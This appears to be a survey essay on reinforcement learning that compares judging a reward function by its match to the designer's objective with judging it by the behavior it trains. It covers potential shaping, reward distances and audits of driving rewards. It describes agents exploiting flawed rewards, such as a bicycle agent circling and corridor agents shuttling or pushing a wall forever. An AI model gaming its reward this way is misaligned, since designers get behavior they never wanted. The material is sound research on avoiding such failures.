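# Judging a reward function by the behavior it trains or by its match to the designer's objective

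## Rewards, policies and what a designer wants

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns to act by trial and error. At each step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state, and the agent receives a number, the reward. A learning algorithm adjusts the agent's behavior to increase its total reward over time, without being shown the right actions. Researchers have used the method to beat the best human players at Go, fly stratospheric balloons and train language models. Roy (2024) explains in *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that part of the method's appeal is that designers can use it on problems they don't know how to solve, as long as they know how to rate solutions.

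Someone still has to choose the rewards, and there are two standards for judging that choice. On the fidelity standard, a reward is good to the extent that it agrees with the designer's objective, which is whatever the designer wants from the agent. On the results standard, a reward is good to the extent that it trains policies, or rules for choosing actions, that serve that objective. The two standards sometimes agree, but some rewards that specify the task exactly train useless agents, and agents can become competent by training on some rewards that contain almost no information about the task.

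### A corridor of five cells

This section uses a toy problem to define its terms. Five cells lie in a row, numbered 0 to 4. The agent starts in cell 0 and can step left or right, but a step left from cell 0 hits a wall and leaves it there. The agent gets a reward of 1 for reaching cell 4, which ends the episode (one run through the task). Every other step gives a reward of 0.

A policy here is a choice of left or right for each cell (or a probability for each). Its return is the sum of the rewards it collects, with later rewards counting for less:

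r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ is 0.9 in the corridor, so a reward loses a tenth of its value with each step of delay. Roy gives the rule of thumb that a discount of γ makes an agent look about 1/(1 − γ) steps ahead, which is ten steps here. The best policy always steps right and collects the reward of 1 on the fourth step, for a return of 0.9³ = 0.729. An agent that steps right, steps back and then walks to the end collects the reward on the sixth step, for a return of 0.590. An agent that always steps left collects nothing. Regret is the amount of the designer's objective that an agent gives up by not following the best policy. It is 0.139 for the agent that doubles back and 0.729 for the one that always steps left.

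Policies come out of a learner, meaning a learning algorithm together with its settings, its network (if it has one) and its starting policy. Q-learning is a standard example. It keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the return to expect from taking action a in state s and acting well afterwards. After each step it moves that estimate part of the way toward

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′),

the reward just received plus the discounted value of the best-looking action in the new state s′. Mostly the agent takes the action with the highest estimate, and now and then it tries a random one. The estimates converge on the true values provided that the learner keeps updating every pair of state and action. Real learners have a training budget, a limited number of steps, samples or updates, and a great deal in the comparison of the two standards turns on what happens before the budget runs out.

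### The objective, the reward and the score

In the corridor, the 1 in cell 4 serves three purposes. It expresses the designer's objective, which one can write as a utility or score over what happens. It is also the training reward, the numbers the learner receives. And it supplies the task score, which somebody uses to judge the trained policy (part of the literature calls this fitness). The three can differ. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues (2012) say the usual practice confounds two roles of reward, evaluation and guidance. They define two utilities for the same history of behavior, one computed from the designer's reward function and one from the agent's. The designer wants the first to be high, while the agent maximizes the second.

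A designer's objective need not start out as a reward. In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) start from preferences over histories, which are sequences of observations and actions. They prove that a reward that depends only on the latest observation and action can express these preferences if and only if the preferences satisfy the four usual axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth about how an earlier event scales the importance of what follows. They treat separately the case in which the designer holds the preferences and a different party, the agent, learns.

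Roy wants a reward to let the agent learn efficiently and to lead to behavior consistent with the designer's intentions. These two demands often conflict, and a small experiment in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness* (Sorg, Singh and Lewis, 2010) shows how severe the conflict can be. The agent is a bird on a three-by-three grid whose rows are dead-end corridors. A worm sits at the end of one corridor, and when the bird eats it, a new worm appears at the end of one of the other two corridors. The designer wants the bird to eat worms, so the objective gives 1 for eating a worm and 0 otherwise. The bird learns a model of its world and plans with it.

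When the bird could see everything and plan at least eight steps ahead, no training reward worked better than the objective itself. Sorg and colleagues then hid the worm until the bird stood on top of it. With the objective still as its reward, the bird ate 0.0000086 worms per step, while a bird moving at random ate 0.0060, about 700 times as many. The likely cause is that a worm never reappears where the bird last ate, so a planner that mistakes what it sees for the whole state keeps going back to an empty cell. They next searched for a better reward among those that combined a term for eating with a term for taking actions the bird had not taken lately in that position. The best one weighted eating at 0.147 and novelty at 0.989. With it the bird ate 0.0745 worms per step, about two thirds of the 0.1153 eaten by an agent that kept track of where it had already looked.

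A reward function that departs from the designer's objective can also train the wrong behavior. Klassen (2016) quotes the best-known case in a set of lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm (1998) were training an agent to ride a bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for driving toward the goal but did not penalize it for driving away. The agent rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 meters around its starting point.

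| | Trained policy good | Trained policy bad |
|---|---|---|
| **Reward close to the objective** | The bird of Sorg and colleagues with full sight and deep planning, paid for worms: optimal | The same bird with the worm hidden, still paid for worms: worse than random |
| **Reward far from the objective** | The bird with the worm hidden, paid mostly for novelty: about two thirds of the best score | The bicycle agent, paid for progress toward the goal but not charged for retreat: rides in circles |

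"Close" and "far" are rough judgments in this table, though researchers have since developed reward distances that quantify them. The worm reward is the objective itself. The novelty reward gives most of its weight to something the designer never asked for, and the bicycle reward lets the agent gain reward by circling. Rewards given only on success add many more cases to the upper right cell, and curiosity bonuses add more to the lower left. Sorg and colleagues built their grid to exhibit the effect, so it shows that both cells contain cases but not how many.

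### Rewards that pose the same problem

Nobody can judge closeness by comparing the raw numbers. Double every reward in the corridor and every return doubles too, so the ranking of policies stays as it was. The same goes for multiplication by any positive constant. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, proved that a second and much less obvious change is equally harmless. Give each state s a number Φ(s), its potential, and add to the reward for each step from s to s′ the quantity

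F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s).

This is potential shaping. Whatever potentials one picks, the best policies for the new reward are the best policies for the old one.

The proof is a cancellation. Along a path s₀, s₁, …, s_T, the discounted extras add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes γΦ(s₁) and the second takes it away again. The second contributes γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes that away. The sum telescopes, and only its two ends survive:

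γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

If the episode ends in a state with potential zero, the first term is zero. If the episode never ends and the potentials are bounded, the first term shrinks toward zero because γ^T does. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on the agent's starting state. This holds on every path, so it also holds on average when transitions are random. Every policy's return from a given start therefore shifts by the same constant, and its regret is unchanged. As Klassen points out, near-optimal policies also stay near-optimal.

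In the corridor, let the potential be minus the distance to the goal: −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0. The first step right then earns an extra 0.9 × (−3) + 4 = 1.3, and the next three earn 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0. Discounted, that is

1.3 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.81 × 1.1 + 0.729 × 1.0 = 4.0.

Every other path from the start also gains exactly 4.0. The agent that pushes against the wall forever earns 0.4 a step, and 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4.0. The agent that steps right and back earns 1.3 and then −0.6, worth 0.76 after discounting. It is then back in cell 0 two steps later, where the remaining reward is worth 0.81 × 4.0 = 3.24, for a total of 4.0. So a loop may well earn some reward. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, warns against the common claim that loops earn nothing; the theorem guarantees only that no policy gains an advantage by looping. With the objective's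 own reward included, the three agents score 4.729, 4.590 and 4.0, in the same order and with the same gaps as before.

*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) notes that even a wrong potential leaves the ranking of policies unchanged, as long as terminal states have potential zero. Suppose the potential is minus the distance from the start, with zero at the goal. Shaping then adds −0.9, −0.8 and −0.7 to the rewards for the first three steps right and +3.0 to the reward for the last. The discounted total of these additions is 0, as it is for every other path.

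Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2020), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*, call two bounded rewards equivalent if positive rescaling and potential shaping can turn one into the other. Equivalent rewards have the same best policies in all environments that share the same states, actions and discount, even if their transitions differ. Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, that any other addition to the reward can make a bad policy optimal unless one assumes more about the environment.

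A reward can easily fall outside the safe class. If the corridor agent gets a bonus of 1 for each step right and nothing for a step left, shuttling between cells 0 and 1 forever is worth 5.26, while walking straight to the goal is worth 4.17. The bicycle example has the same flaw. A flat bonus for every step would be harmless in a task that never ends, because it amounts to shaping with a constant potential. But the corridor episode ends at cell 4 and the bonus ends with it, so any bonus above one ninth makes it better never to arrive. Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, add that the potential must be zero in the last state of an episode that the trainer cuts off early, because otherwise a leftover term biases the return. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) studies rewards written by language models. These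 rewards do not have the potential form, so they lack its guarantee. The paper also notes that bonuses repeated at every step can favor delay.

Shaping leaves the choice of policy unchanged, but it can change the preferences a reward expresses. This matters to anyone who reads the reward as a statement of what the designer wants. Bowling and colleagues prove that the reward expressing a set of preferences is unique up to positive scaling, which leaves no freedom to shape. The two results are compatible because the preferences in their theorem cover finite histories, including unfinished ones, for which the term γ^T Φ(s_T) has not yet vanished. After two steps in the corridor, an agent in cell 2 and an agent still at the wall have both earned 0 under the original reward, but 2.38 and 0.76 under the shaped one, so shaping has added a preference between the two unfinished walks.

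Equivalent rewards can also differ greatly in how well a learner learns from them. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that adding shaping rewards produces the same updates as raising the learner's initial Q estimates by the potential. Shaping can therefore mislead a learner, just as poor initial estimates can. Suppose a Q-learner starts with all its estimates at zero, always picks the action with the highest estimate and breaks ties at random. On the corridor's original reward, it moves at random until it reaches cell 4, and its estimates then gradually lead it back there. On the shaped reward, even with the perfectly accurate distance potential, its first step may be into the wall. That step earns 0.4, which raises the estimate for "left" above the estimate for "right", so the learner pushes against the wall forever. Occasional random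 actions would eventually free it, but the delay would use up some of its training time.

Müller and Kudenko found the same kind of dependence in an experiment where an agent had to cross a 25-by-25 grid from one corner to the opposite one. They used the true optimal value of each state as the potential, which is about the best potential possible. On the same task with the same shaped reward, a learner whose estimates started at zero converged quickly, while learners that started at −1 or 1 had still not converged after 100,000 steps.

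## The view that a reward should match the designer's objective

Supporters of the fidelity standard see results like Müller and Kudenko's as a reason not to judge a reward by the behavior one learner acquires from it. A bad policy may be due to the reward or to the learner, and the policy alone does not show which. Gleave and colleagues call it a false negative when a reward matches what the user wants but the algorithm fails to optimize it.

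They also worry about false positives, where a flawed reward function trains behavior that looks correct. Suppose an agent can reach three states, A, B and C, and the user likes A best and C least. A learned reward ranks A first but reverses B and C. The agent goes to A, as the user wants. If a change after deployment makes A unreachable, the agent goes to C instead of B. Watching the agent in the original environment could not have revealed the error, but comparing the reward's ranking with the user's would reveal it before anyone trains an agent.

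A faithful reward should also be more robust to stronger optimization. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) distinguish outcomes a designer cares about, such as fuel cost and collisions, from behavior that usually accompanies good outcomes, such as keeping to the middle of the lane. If a reward weighs the outcomes correctly, a stronger optimizer may accept a worse result on one for a better result on another, but only where this raises the total. If the reward also includes lane-keeping, a stronger optimizer can keep increasing that part of the reward while the drive as a whole gets worse. Their advice is to "specify how to measure outcomes, not how to achieve them", and they find much the same rule in the standard textbooks. Hints about good driving can go into the starting policy, the initial value estimates or a separate shaping term.

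### Which goals a reward can express

This view assumes that a matching reward exists. According to Richard Sutton's reward hypothesis, one always does, since whatever we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of a single number that the agent receives. The five conditions of Bowling and colleagues determine when one exists. They apply to preferences over single histories and over lotteries, in which chance picks the history.

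Four of the conditions come from expected utility theory. The designer must be able to compare any two lotteries, though they may rank equally, and the designer's preferences must not form a cycle. Independence means that mixing two options with the same alternative does not change which one the designer prefers. Someone who prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin toss between an apple and chocolate to the same toss between a banana and chocolate, however the coin is weighted. Continuity means that if the apple is best and the chocolate worst, some gamble between those two is exactly as good as the banana.

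The fifth condition is their own and concerns time. Put the same transition t in front of two histories, and the strength of the preference between them must shrink by a factor γ(t) between 0 and 1 (a factor of 1 leaves it as it was). Preferences meet all five conditions exactly when there are a reward r and a discount γ for which the utility u of a history obeys

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) · u(h).

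In the corridor example, γ(t) is 0.9 at every step. In general, the discount may vary between transitions, and the preferences determine its value. The proof assistant Lean has checked a version of the theorem. Bowling and colleagues extend the theorem to a designer who sees more than the agent does, by defining the preferences over the designer's observations instead of the agent's.

Some ordinary-sounding goals fail the conditions. Suppose a taxi should earn as much as possible provided that it is not late on average. Plan A earns 1 and arrives on time, plan B earns 3 and arrives ten minutes late, and plan C earns nothing and arrives ten minutes early. The designer prefers A to B because B breaks the rule. But a coin toss between B and C is on time on average and earns an average of 1.5, while a coin toss between A and C earns an average of 0.5. The designer therefore prefers the toss between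 B and C, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with constraints of this kind can also violate continuity.

Risk aversion causes a different problem. In one of their examples, an agent receives a reward of 0 or 1 at random and then chooses between 0 and 1 for its second reward. If the designer penalizes variance heavily enough (by more than 2 per unit when the odds are even), the agent should choose the opposite of what it first received, so that the total is always 1. A policy that depends only on the current state cannot do this, because the state does not include the first reward. Adding the missing history to the state fixes the problem. Ávila Pires, Rowland and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Return Distributions with Distributional Dynamic Programming*, add a running tally of past rewards, which they call stock. This lets them handle goals such as maximizing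 conditional value-at-risk, the average of the worst outcomes.

The theorem implies that if a designer's preferences are coherent and the state contains enough information, some reward expresses those preferences. It doesn't help the designer write that reward by hand and get the weights right.

### Driving rewards that rank a crash above staying parked

Knox and colleagues examined how well researchers match reward functions to their objectives. They collected 19 papers on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving, mostly from leading robotics and machine learning venues, and studied ten of them closely, usually with help from the people who wrote them. They then applied eight sanity checks. One is to look for loopholes in the behavior of trained agents, but most don't require a trained agent.

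One check compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Nobody would choose the crash. There was enough information to calculate both returns for nine of the ten reward functions, and seven of those nine gave the crash the higher return.

The two that passed then faced a harder check, which uses the break-even point from the continuity axiom. Find the probability p of a successful trip at which driving and staying parked are worth the same:

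G(parked) = p · G(success) + (1 − p) · G(crash).

Here G is the return of a whole drive. A toy reward from *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues, 2025) gives 10 for a successful drive, 0 for staying parked and −50 for a crash. The equation gives p = 5/6, or five successful trips for each crash. Since the crash comes halfway through a trip, the car covers 5.5 trip lengths per crash. If a trip is 10 kilometers, this reward ranks driving above parking for any car that averages more than 55 kilometers between crashes.

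Knox and colleagues did this calculation for the published rewards and compared the results with estimates for American drivers. Their low benchmark was a legally drunk driver aged 16 or 17, whose crash rate they estimated at 37 times that of a sober one. Even under the strictest of the nine rewards, driving scored higher than parking for a car that crashed 2,000 times as often as the drunk teenager.

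One of the nine came from work on a racing video game, and Knox and colleagues say that real-world safety standards should not apply to it. They also summed rewards without discounting, which they consider right for drives that end, although nearly all the papers discounted during training. More importantly, they audited which driving would earn more reward, not how the trained cars drove. They saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in this literature, and they suggest this is because the designers would have noticed a catastrophe and adjusted the rewards until it went away.

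Eight teams described their design process to Knox and colleagues, and all eight had followed roughly the same steps. They picked some features, gave each a weight, trained an agent, looked at how it drove, and changed the weights or the features until they were satisfied. This process fits the reward to one algorithm and one length of training. Knox and colleagues suspect that designers then train the final agent for longer than any agent they watched while tuning, and add that comparisons between algorithms will tend to favor the one used for tuning.

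The process also puts advice about how to drive into the reward. Thirteen of the 19 papers clearly rewarded behavior such as staying near the center of the lane, steering straight or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is acting unpredictably. For the eight shaped rewards in the closely studied group, no paper stated which part was the true objective and which part was there to help learning. One of those papers reported that its cars missed the best racing line partly because they always tried to stay in the middle of the track.

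A good objection to the crash test is that if the penalty for a collision is realistic, an agent that still drives badly will correctly learn not to drive at all, and will never get the practice it needs. Knox and colleagues accept that this can happen. They suggest starting from a better policy, or beginning with a small collision penalty and raising it to its true value as the driving improves. The temporary reward is then a training aid, and the final one still defines the task. They also allow a designer to change the true reward after watching an agent, provided the change reflects a new understanding of what good driving is.

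### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

The crash test finds a flaw in a reward function but does not measure how far the function is from the objective as a whole. To measure that distance, Gleave and colleagues developed the Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC), which compares two reward functions without training a policy on either.

The first step removes potential shaping. EPIC replaces the reward for each transition from s to s′ with

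C(R)(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + E[γR(s′, A, S′) − R(s, A, S′) − γR(S, A, S′)],

where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states drawn independently. In words: take the reward, add the discounted average reward for leaving the state where the step ends, subtract the average reward for leaving the state where it starts, and subtract the discounted average of all rewards. Raising the potential of s lowers the reward for the step, but it lowers the average reward for leaving s by just as much, so the subtraction cancels the change.

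The corridor shows the cancellation in numbers. Count every pair of cells as a possible transition, including jumps the agent cannot make, and pay 1 for any arrival in cell 4. The average reward for leaving any cell is then 0.2. For the step from cell 0 to cell 1, which pays nothing, the formula gives

0 + 0.9 × 0.2 − 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.2 = −0.2.

With the distance potential, the same step pays 1.3. The average reward is now 1.4 for leaving cell 1, 2.4 for leaving cell 0 and 0.4 overall, so the formula gives

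1.3 + 0.9 × 1.4 − 2.4 − 0.9 × 0.4 = −0.2.

The two rewards agree in the same way on every other transition.

In the second step, EPIC takes a set of transitions, the coverage distribution, and calculates the correlation ρ between the two standardized rewards across it. Correlation ignores positive rescaling, so doubling a reward changes nothing. The last step turns the correlation into a distance:

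D = √((1 − ρ)/2).

A correlation of 1 gives a distance of 0, a correlation of 0 gives about 0.71, and a correlation of −1 gives 1. The distance between the corridor's plain and shaped rewards is 0.

A small distance limits the harm from training on the wrong reward. Let R_A be the objective and R_B the training reward, and let π_A and π_B be the best policies for each. Gleave and colleagues prove that

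G_A(π_A) − G_A(π_B) ≤ 16 · K · ‖R_A‖₂ · D(R_A, R_B) / (1 − γ).

The left side is the regret, measured by the objective, from following the best policy for the training reward. On the right, ‖R_A‖₂ is the typical size of the objective's rewards over the coverage distribution. K is large enough that, at every time step, neither policy makes any transition more than K times as often as it appears in the coverage distribution. The bound holds in untested environments as long as the coverage distribution includes the transitions that occur there.

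The bound is loose. The corridor has 50 combinations of state, action and next state, so K is 50 with uniform coverage, and ‖R_A‖₂ is about 0.45. The right side is then roughly 3,600 times the distance. No policy can lose more than 0.729 from the start, so the bound is informative only when the distance is below about 0.0002.

Measured distances were more useful than the bound implies. Gleave and colleagues used four methods to learn rewards for a maze in which an agent must get around a wall to reach a goal. They then trained new policies on each learned reward and scored them with the true reward, in the original maze and in another with the wall moved.

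| How the reward was learned | EPIC distance from the true reward | Score in the original maze | Score in the altered maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward, for comparison | about 0 | −5.19 | −6.59 |
| Regression on reward labels | 0.036 | −5.47 | −6.30 |
| Comparisons of trajectories | 0.069 | −5.57 | −5.04 |
| Imitation of an expert, reward depends on state only | 0.572 | −27.3 | −22.7 |
| Imitation of an expert, reward depends on state and action | 0.776 | −30.7 | −29.0 |

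The two imitation methods produce a policy alongside the reward. In the original maze, those policies scored −5.43 and −5.05, about as well as a policy trained on the true reward, so anyone who judged the rewards by these policies would have accepted both. But a new learner starting from scratch visited other parts of the maze, where the rewards were wrong. This result illustrates the argument for matching the designer's objective, although it covers only one maze and four learned rewards.

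### What the later distances change

EPIC averages over impossible transitions, such as the jumps in the corridor, where a learned reward may have meaningless values. In 2022 Blake Wulfe and colleagues proposed the Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), which uses a model of the environment to draw states that can follow s and states that can follow s′, instead of random next states. One of its terms still pairs a state from the first group with one from the second, and the transition between them may be impossible. Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023) point out in *STARC* that DARD came with no regret bound. In their example, three states form a fixed cycle and both rewards are zero on every possible transition. All policies are equally good, but the DARD distance between the rewards is positive because they differ on transitions that never occur.

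Skalse and colleagues, who include Gleave, also find fault with EPIC. They think its bound, which they don't dispute, limits the wrong quantity. A designer needs to know how large the loss is relative to the gap between the best and worst policies. EPIC's bound grows with the raw size of the rewards, which can be enormous even when the gap is tiny. Shaping the corridor with potentials in the thousands, for example, makes the rewards huge but leaves the gap at 0.729. A loss of 0.7 would then look negligible next to the rewards, although it is nearly the whole gap. They prove that EPIC gives no upper bound on worst-case regret when regret is measured relative to the gap.

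It gives no lower bound either. Some pairs of rewards rank all policies identically in every environment and still have a positive EPIC distance, so a large distance doesn't necessarily mean that anything can go wrong.

Their own family of distances, Standardised Reward Comparison (STARC), ignores one more harmless difference between rewards. Suppose an action leads to a fair coin toss. One reward gives 1 for heads and 0 for tails, and another gives 0.5 either way. Every policy has the same expected return under both rewards. STARC removes both this kind of difference and potential shaping, divides each reward by its size, and measures the distance between the results. One way to remove these differences is to pick any fixed policy, such as acting at random, estimate each state's value under it, and use those values as potentials.

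The resulting guarantee covers any two policies, π₁ and π₂, where the training reward R₂ rates π₂ at least as highly as π₁. For some constant U,

J₁(π₁) − J₁(π₂) ≤ U · (max J₁ − min J₁) · d(R₁, R₂),

where J₁ is the expected return under the objective R₁ and d is the STARC distance. Neither policy has to be optimal, so the limit applies at every stage of training, however hard the learner optimizes. Skalse and colleagues prove a matching lower bound, too: if the distance is large, there are two policies for which switching to the one the training reward favors really does cost that much, up to another constant. A distance of zero means that the two rewards rank all policies the same way. Any other distance with both properties must agree with STARC up to constant factors.

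Across 49,152 pairs of rewards in small random environments, the correlation between distance and actual regret was 0.778 for EPIC, 0.782 for DARD and 0.856 for a STARC distance built in the same style. A different way of measuring size raised the STARC figure to 0.873. The estimates were noisier in a simulated robot arm. They put the rewards in the right order, but the values were far off. A shaped copy of the true reward, whose real distance from it is 0, was estimated at 0.90, and the negative of the true reward at 1.71.

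STARC gives up some of the generality that made EPIC attractive in exchange for its guarantees. If the coin in the example becomes biased after deployment, the two rewards are no longer interchangeable, and a distance calculated for the fair coin does not reflect the difference. Skalse and colleagues answer that one can instead calculate the distance in the new environment, which requires samples from it.

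Nyanhongo, Henrique and Santos (2025), in *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity*, raise two practical complaints. STARC distances need value estimates, which can take about as much computation as the training they were meant to avoid. EPIC and DARD rely on samples that contain most transitions, which samples usually don't. A ten-by-ten grid has at least 10,000 conceivable transitions, but an agent that moves one cell at a time can make fewer than 400 of them. Missing transitions distort EPIC's averages. In an eight-state example, the standardized value should always have been the same, but its standard deviation was 2.84 with a third of the transitions missing and 7.36 with about three quarters missing.

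The Sparsity Resilient Reward Distance averages over states that follow one another in the sample and adds further terms to cancel the leftover shaping. If M is the largest potential and Z the largest unshaped reward, the remaining shaping error is at most M/(3Z), compared with 2M/(3Z) for DARD and M/Z for EPIC. The proof assumes that both samples contain the same transitions and that few of the ordinary forward steps are missing.

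Nyanhongo and colleagues tested each distance by using it to identify the agent a reward function came from, in settings including grids, StarCraft II and hospital records. The new distance was significantly more accurate than EPIC in 22 of 28 comparisons and than DARD in 24. With hand-written rewards in StarCraft II, its accuracy was 76.5%, compared with 67.4% for EPIC. This is good evidence that the new distance can discount shaping when data is sparse, but a distance that identifies agents accurately may not predict regret well.

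### Comparing a reward with a person's ranking

All of these distances are measured from the true reward, which designers rarely have. Gleave and colleagues suggest using a large set of human data to build a good stand-in once. If the stand-in is within ε of the true reward, any other reward is at most ε further from the true reward than from the stand-in. They also suggest comparing rewards learned by different methods, on the theory that a large cluster of similar rewards is more likely to be right.

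Muslimani and colleagues go to the person directly. Their Trajectory Alignment Coefficient compares a human ranking of trajectories with the ranking that a reward function's returns imply. It is a standard rank correlation, Kendall's tau-b:

(P − Q) / √((P + Q + X)(P + Q + Y)).

P is the number of pairs on which the two rankings agree, and Q is the number on which they disagree. X is the number of pairs tied only in the reward's ranking, and Y is the number tied only in the person's. The result ranges from 1 for complete agreement to −1 for complete reversal. Potential shaping does not change it in tasks without a time limit, provided the compared trajectories start from the same distribution of states.

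The worked example adds a gamble to the toy driving reward from above. The gamble succeeds nine times in ten and crashes once. Its expected return is 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 50 = 4, so the reward ranks it above staying parked, while a person would rank it below. The reward and the person agree on the other five of the six pairs, so the coefficient is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. The coefficient counts every pair equally, regardless of what is at stake, even though the one disagreement here is over whether to accept a crash every tenth trip.

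Muslimani and colleagues tested whether the coefficient helps people choose between reward functions. They gave 11 practitioners pairs of reward functions for a small grid game in which an agent must drink before it can eat. The participants saw 12 ranked trajectories and chose the reward function that best fitted the ranking. When they saw only the reward functions, they chose the one that trained better policies 65% of the time. This rose to 93% when they also saw the coefficient, and to 95% when they saw both the coefficient and a plot of the rankings. The ranking came from the game's own score, used as a substitute for an expert's judgment, and the study did not measure how long a real expert would have needed to produce it.

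In a follow-up, *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) gave 11 practitioners the harder task of setting the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a simulation in which a craft has to land between two flags. All 11 could see the return their weights gave to each trajectory, and six also saw the coefficient. Agents trained on the final rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time in the group that saw the coefficient and 20% of the time in the other group. The difference was statistically significant, but its size is uncertain because the groups were tiny and the standard errors were 18 and 20 points. Agents trained on the environment's default reward landed on the pad 100% of the time.

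Participants in both groups adjusted their weights more than 40 times on average, so the researchers automated the work. They replaced the count of agreeing pairs with a smooth function of the difference in returns, which a program can increase directly by adjusting the reward. In the racing game Gran Turismo 7, they used this method to learn a reward from comparisons that favored faster laps. Agents trained with that reward lapped in 270.7 seconds on average, against 276.0 with the default reward and 277.7 with the usual loss for learning from preferences. In Lunar Lander, the smoothed version reached 70% and the usual loss 50%, but this difference could easily be chance.

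Both user studies scored a reward by the policies it trained. That was a sensible way to test whether the coefficient is useful, but it means the evidence for this measure of how well a reward matches the designer's objective comes from judging rewards by their results.

### Low error on the data and high regret in use

A learned reward can be very accurate on its data and still ruin the policy trained on it. Suppose somebody records walks down the corridor, and only one transition in 10,000 is a push against the left wall. A program trained on the recordings learns a reward that is correct except for that push, which it scores at 1 instead of 0, so its average error is 0.0001. An agent trained on this reward will learn that pushing against the wall forever is worth 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, while walking to the goal is worth 0.729. It will stay at the wall and achieve none of the designer's objective.

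Skalse and colleagues explain that a reward function's accuracy on a test set is evidence only about its accuracy in similar situations, and optimizing the reward takes the agent to different ones. In EPIC's bound, the factor K accounts for this difference. The trained agent makes the push on every step, while the data contain it once in 10,000 steps, so K is at least 10,000 and the bound does not rule out a disaster.

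Gleave and colleagues built a reward called Mirage to show that EPIC itself can fail in this way. Mirage matches the true reward for their maze everywhere except near one spot on the wrong side of the wall, where the reward is higher than at the goal. An agent that moves at random seldom reaches that spot, and an expert almost never does. Mirage's distance from the true reward was 0.017 when measured on random movement, smaller than that of any of the learned rewards, and 0.00005 when measured on the expert's movements. But policies trained on Mirage scored −30.4, about as badly as those trained on the worst of the learned rewards.

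They reply that the coverage was too narrow. When they mixed the expert's movements with random ones, the expert's took the agent around the wall, the random ones took it off the path, and the measured distance rose to 0.397. They add that training a policy and watching it has the same weakness, since it too gives information only about the transitions that come up in the test. On this view, Mirage and the faulty corridor reward are no argument against the fidelity standard, because both rewards were unfaithful and their fidelity had been measured on the wrong transitions.

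I find that reply right as far as the definition goes, but it leaves the designer with a hard practical task.

The mixture worked because Gleave and colleagues already had an expert that could get around the wall. A designer training the first competent agent for a task has no such expert. Covering all transitions evenly does not solve this in a large environment, because K grows with the number of possible transitions and most of the sample covers events that never happen. Muslimani and colleagues had the same problem when they needed varied trajectories for people to rank, and they got them by partly training agents on several different rewards.

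## The view that a reward should be judged by the behavior it trains

Reward distances treat a reward and its shaped copies as interchangeable. But a designer still has to pick one, and Sowerby, Zhou and Littman (2022) point out in *Designing Rewards for Fast Learning* that agents learn faster from some than from others. People who judge a reward by the behavior it trains go further and treat the reward as a setting of the agent, like its learning rate. For them, the right reward is whichever one produces the best behavior, even if it isn't close to the designer's objective.

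Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) gave this view a precise form in *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, with animals in mind. Evolution favors animals that leave many offspring, but animals find many other things rewarding. A hungry rat may explore an unfamiliar place before it eats, and monkeys will press a bar for a chance to look out of a window. In a longer paper, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning* (2010), Singh, Lewis and colleagues argue that exploration and play are rewarding because they helped animals' ancestors survive and reproduce. A designer can likewise choose an artificial agent's reward by its effect on what the agent achieves.

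### The optimal reward problem

Singh, Lewis and Barto define the optimal reward r* for an agent as

r* = arg max_{r ∈ 𝓡} E_{M ∼ P} E_{h ∼ ⟨A(r), M⟩} [F(h)].

Here h is a history, the full record of what the agent observed and did over its lifetime, and F(h) is its task score, or fitness. M is an environment drawn from the distribution P. A is the agent with its learning algorithm, settings, starting estimates and everything else fixed except the reward, and A(r) is that agent with r as its training reward. The agent and the environment may both behave randomly, so the same pair can produce many different histories, and ⟨A(r), M⟩ gives the probability of each. The two E's average the score over histories and environments. 𝓡 is the set of candidate rewards, and "arg max" picks the candidate with the highest average.

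To estimate that average, a designer gives the agent a candidate reward, runs it for one lifetime in a randomly chosen environment, records the score and repeats. The candidate appears in the formula only inside A(r), so it can affect the score only through the agent's behavior, and nothing in the formula compares r with F. The score covers the whole lifetime, including the early period when the agent is still learning and performs poorly.

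If the candidates include the designer's objective, written as a reward, then r* scores at least as well on average as the objective does. This is true because r* is defined as the candidate with the highest average score, and it would be true even if all the other candidates were useless. Only an experiment can show whether some other reward beats the objective, and by how much. The guarantee also applies only to true averages. A search that judges each candidate by a few noisy runs may choose one that was merely lucky, and even r* itself may do worse than the objective in some of the environments.

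The corridor from the first section shows why the formula includes the agent. Suppose an agent knows the layout, looks d steps ahead before every move, and takes the first step of the best path it finds. If the only reward is 1 for reaching cell 4, an agent with d = 1 moves at random until it reaches cell 3. Adding a bonus of 1 for every step right makes moving back and forth worth more than reaching the goal. But the agent with d = 1 still walks straight to the goal, because it only compares 1 for a step right with 0 for a step left.

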